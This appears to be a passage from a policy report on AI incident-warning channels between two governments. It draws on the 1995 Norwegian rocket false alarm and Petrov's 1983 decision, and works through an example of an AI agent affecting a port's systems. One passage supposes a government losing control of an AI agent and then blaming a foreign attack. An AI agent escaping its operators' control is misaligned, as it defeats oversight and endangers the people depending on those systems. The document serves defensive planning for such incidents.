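A true warning can also fail if it never reaches the people who need it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russia mistook it for an American missile, according to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. He reportedly had ten minutes to decide, but Russian observers soon saw that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

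Accounts differ on how close Yeltsin came to ordering an attack. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Russia never officially disclosed the details. The Russian military insisted that its command system had worked properly by stopping the alarm in time.

The scientists had notified 30 countries, including Russia. EUCOM reports that the Russians received the notice but did not pass it to their radar technicians. The Nuclear Museum believes a bureaucratic error probably kept the notice from reaching Russian officials at all. In both accounts, the radar crews did not know the launch was coming.

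The Norwegian foreign ministry's letter of 21 December 1994 was also easy to overlook. The ministry asked embassies in Oslo to inform their governments of three launches, which could take place on any morning over almost four weeks. It said one rocket had four stages but didn't mention that this rocket was larger than anything previously launched from the site. There had been more than 600 earlier launches, so a reader could easily have taken the letter for another routine notice. The ministry also told the embassies that they didn't need to reply.

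Chatham House, a London research institute, concludes that sharing information matters even when relations are friendly, as they were in 1995. An incident channel must also get the information to the right person. A should put what is unusual in the first line of its alert and ask B to confirm that the port's engineers have received it. For a planned event, such as a risky test, the sender should give notice again shortly before it begins.

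### How governments could misuse the channel

There is no public evidence that anyone has misused an AI incident channel, but the potential for abuse is obvious because a warning can make a rival switch off an important system. For example, A could invent a flaw in QuayDesk to disrupt B's shipping during a trade dispute. It could also claim that a popular AI model is dangerous, so that B's companies stop using it while A's companies catch up.

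B can protect itself against false alarms by starting with a small, reversible precaution and checking the alert before it does anything more disruptive. This also gives A less reason to lie, because A would be risking its reputation to cause only an hour's disruption. But if B waits for proof before taking even a small precaution, it may act too late on a true warning.

A could also send a warning to see how B reacts. B's reply and what happens next might reveal who handles emergencies, how quickly they work and which systems they consider most important. B can limit this by sending the same short acknowledgement from the same office each time, without describing what it has done. It can't hide everything, since any shipping company would notice that QuayDesk was offline.

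An early message can determine who gets blamed before anyone has investigated. Dylan and Maguire report that after Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, the Russian state spread fabricated intelligence to divert blame from itself. A government that had lost control of an AI agent could similarly rush out an alert blaming a foreign attack. Keeping accusations out of technical messages would help. The two governments should also agree that sending the first alert is not evidence of innocence, and B should preserve its own logs before relying on A's account.

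Too many trivial reports can make the channel useless even if they are all true. If A were 90 percent likely to send an alert whether or not there was a serious danger, B would learn nothing from an alert, and its belief in the worked example would stay at 20 percent. The governments can reserve the urgent line for incidents above an agreed threshold and put minor ones in a weekly bulletin. They shouldn't cap the number of urgent alerts, since a government might have a real emergency after reaching its limit.

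Requests for more detail can be a form of espionage. B might ask for the agent's full record when it mainly wants to study the agent, or A might offer help to get a map of the port's network. Whoever asks should explain which protective step depends on the answer. The other side may then be able to send a detection rule instead, or let a third party check the claim. These limits could slow honest technicians, so the governments should agree in advance on a short list of questions that each will answer immediately.

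### What to prepare before an incident

The most useful remedy is to give B facts it can check alone, because these can persuade B even if it distrusts A. A should therefore move one file name and location from its technical annex into the first alert. This would add only a line and reveal little that B couldn't find on its own machines.

The check should be as independent of the warning as possible. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, checked other satellites in the same system, and their readings matched. But he had no confirmation from radar, and he thought a real first strike would involve more missiles from more than one base, so he reported a false alarm. Chatham House explains that sunlight reflecting on the satellite's sensors had caused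 the error. B's officer should likewise put more weight on the port's own logs than on a second message from A.

Regular exchanges about minor incidents would give each side a record to judge the other by. In the worked example, B initially puts the chance of A sending an alert without a real danger at 30 percent. B would act on a bare alert if that estimate fell below 22.5 percent, so a modest improvement in A's reputation could change the decision. But a government gives up little by being honest about minor faults, and a patient one could use that honesty to make one important lie more believable.

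Drills would help prevent a repeat of the 1995 failure. The former officer in The Cipher Brief recommends that decision-makers practise acting on warnings and that a named official be responsible for doing so. A and B could send each other clearly marked exercise messages about a fictional port and measure how long each one takes to reach an engineer. Each side would learn something about how quickly the other passes warnings on, but not how its real networks are laid out.

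Authentication protects governments A and B from alerts forged by a third party. A can sign each message with a secret digital key, and B can check the signature with a matching public key that A provided in advance. A should include the date and a message number in the signed text so nobody can pass off an old alert as new. The signature shows only that the sender had A's key, so B should also call a known number before taking a major step. These checks help B confirm that A sent the alert, but the alert may still be false.

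Correcting a mistaken warning quickly can also make later warnings more believable. Suppose A learns that the agent never reached the crane-scheduling server. Telling B immediately would let the port restart its cranes and give B some evidence that A doesn't exploit false alarms. B's leaders should also protect a duty officer who stopped the cranes for good reasons, or other officers may wait too long next time. The former officer in The Cipher Brief considers this the hardest change, because senior leaders have to defend people whose precautions turned out to be unnecessary.
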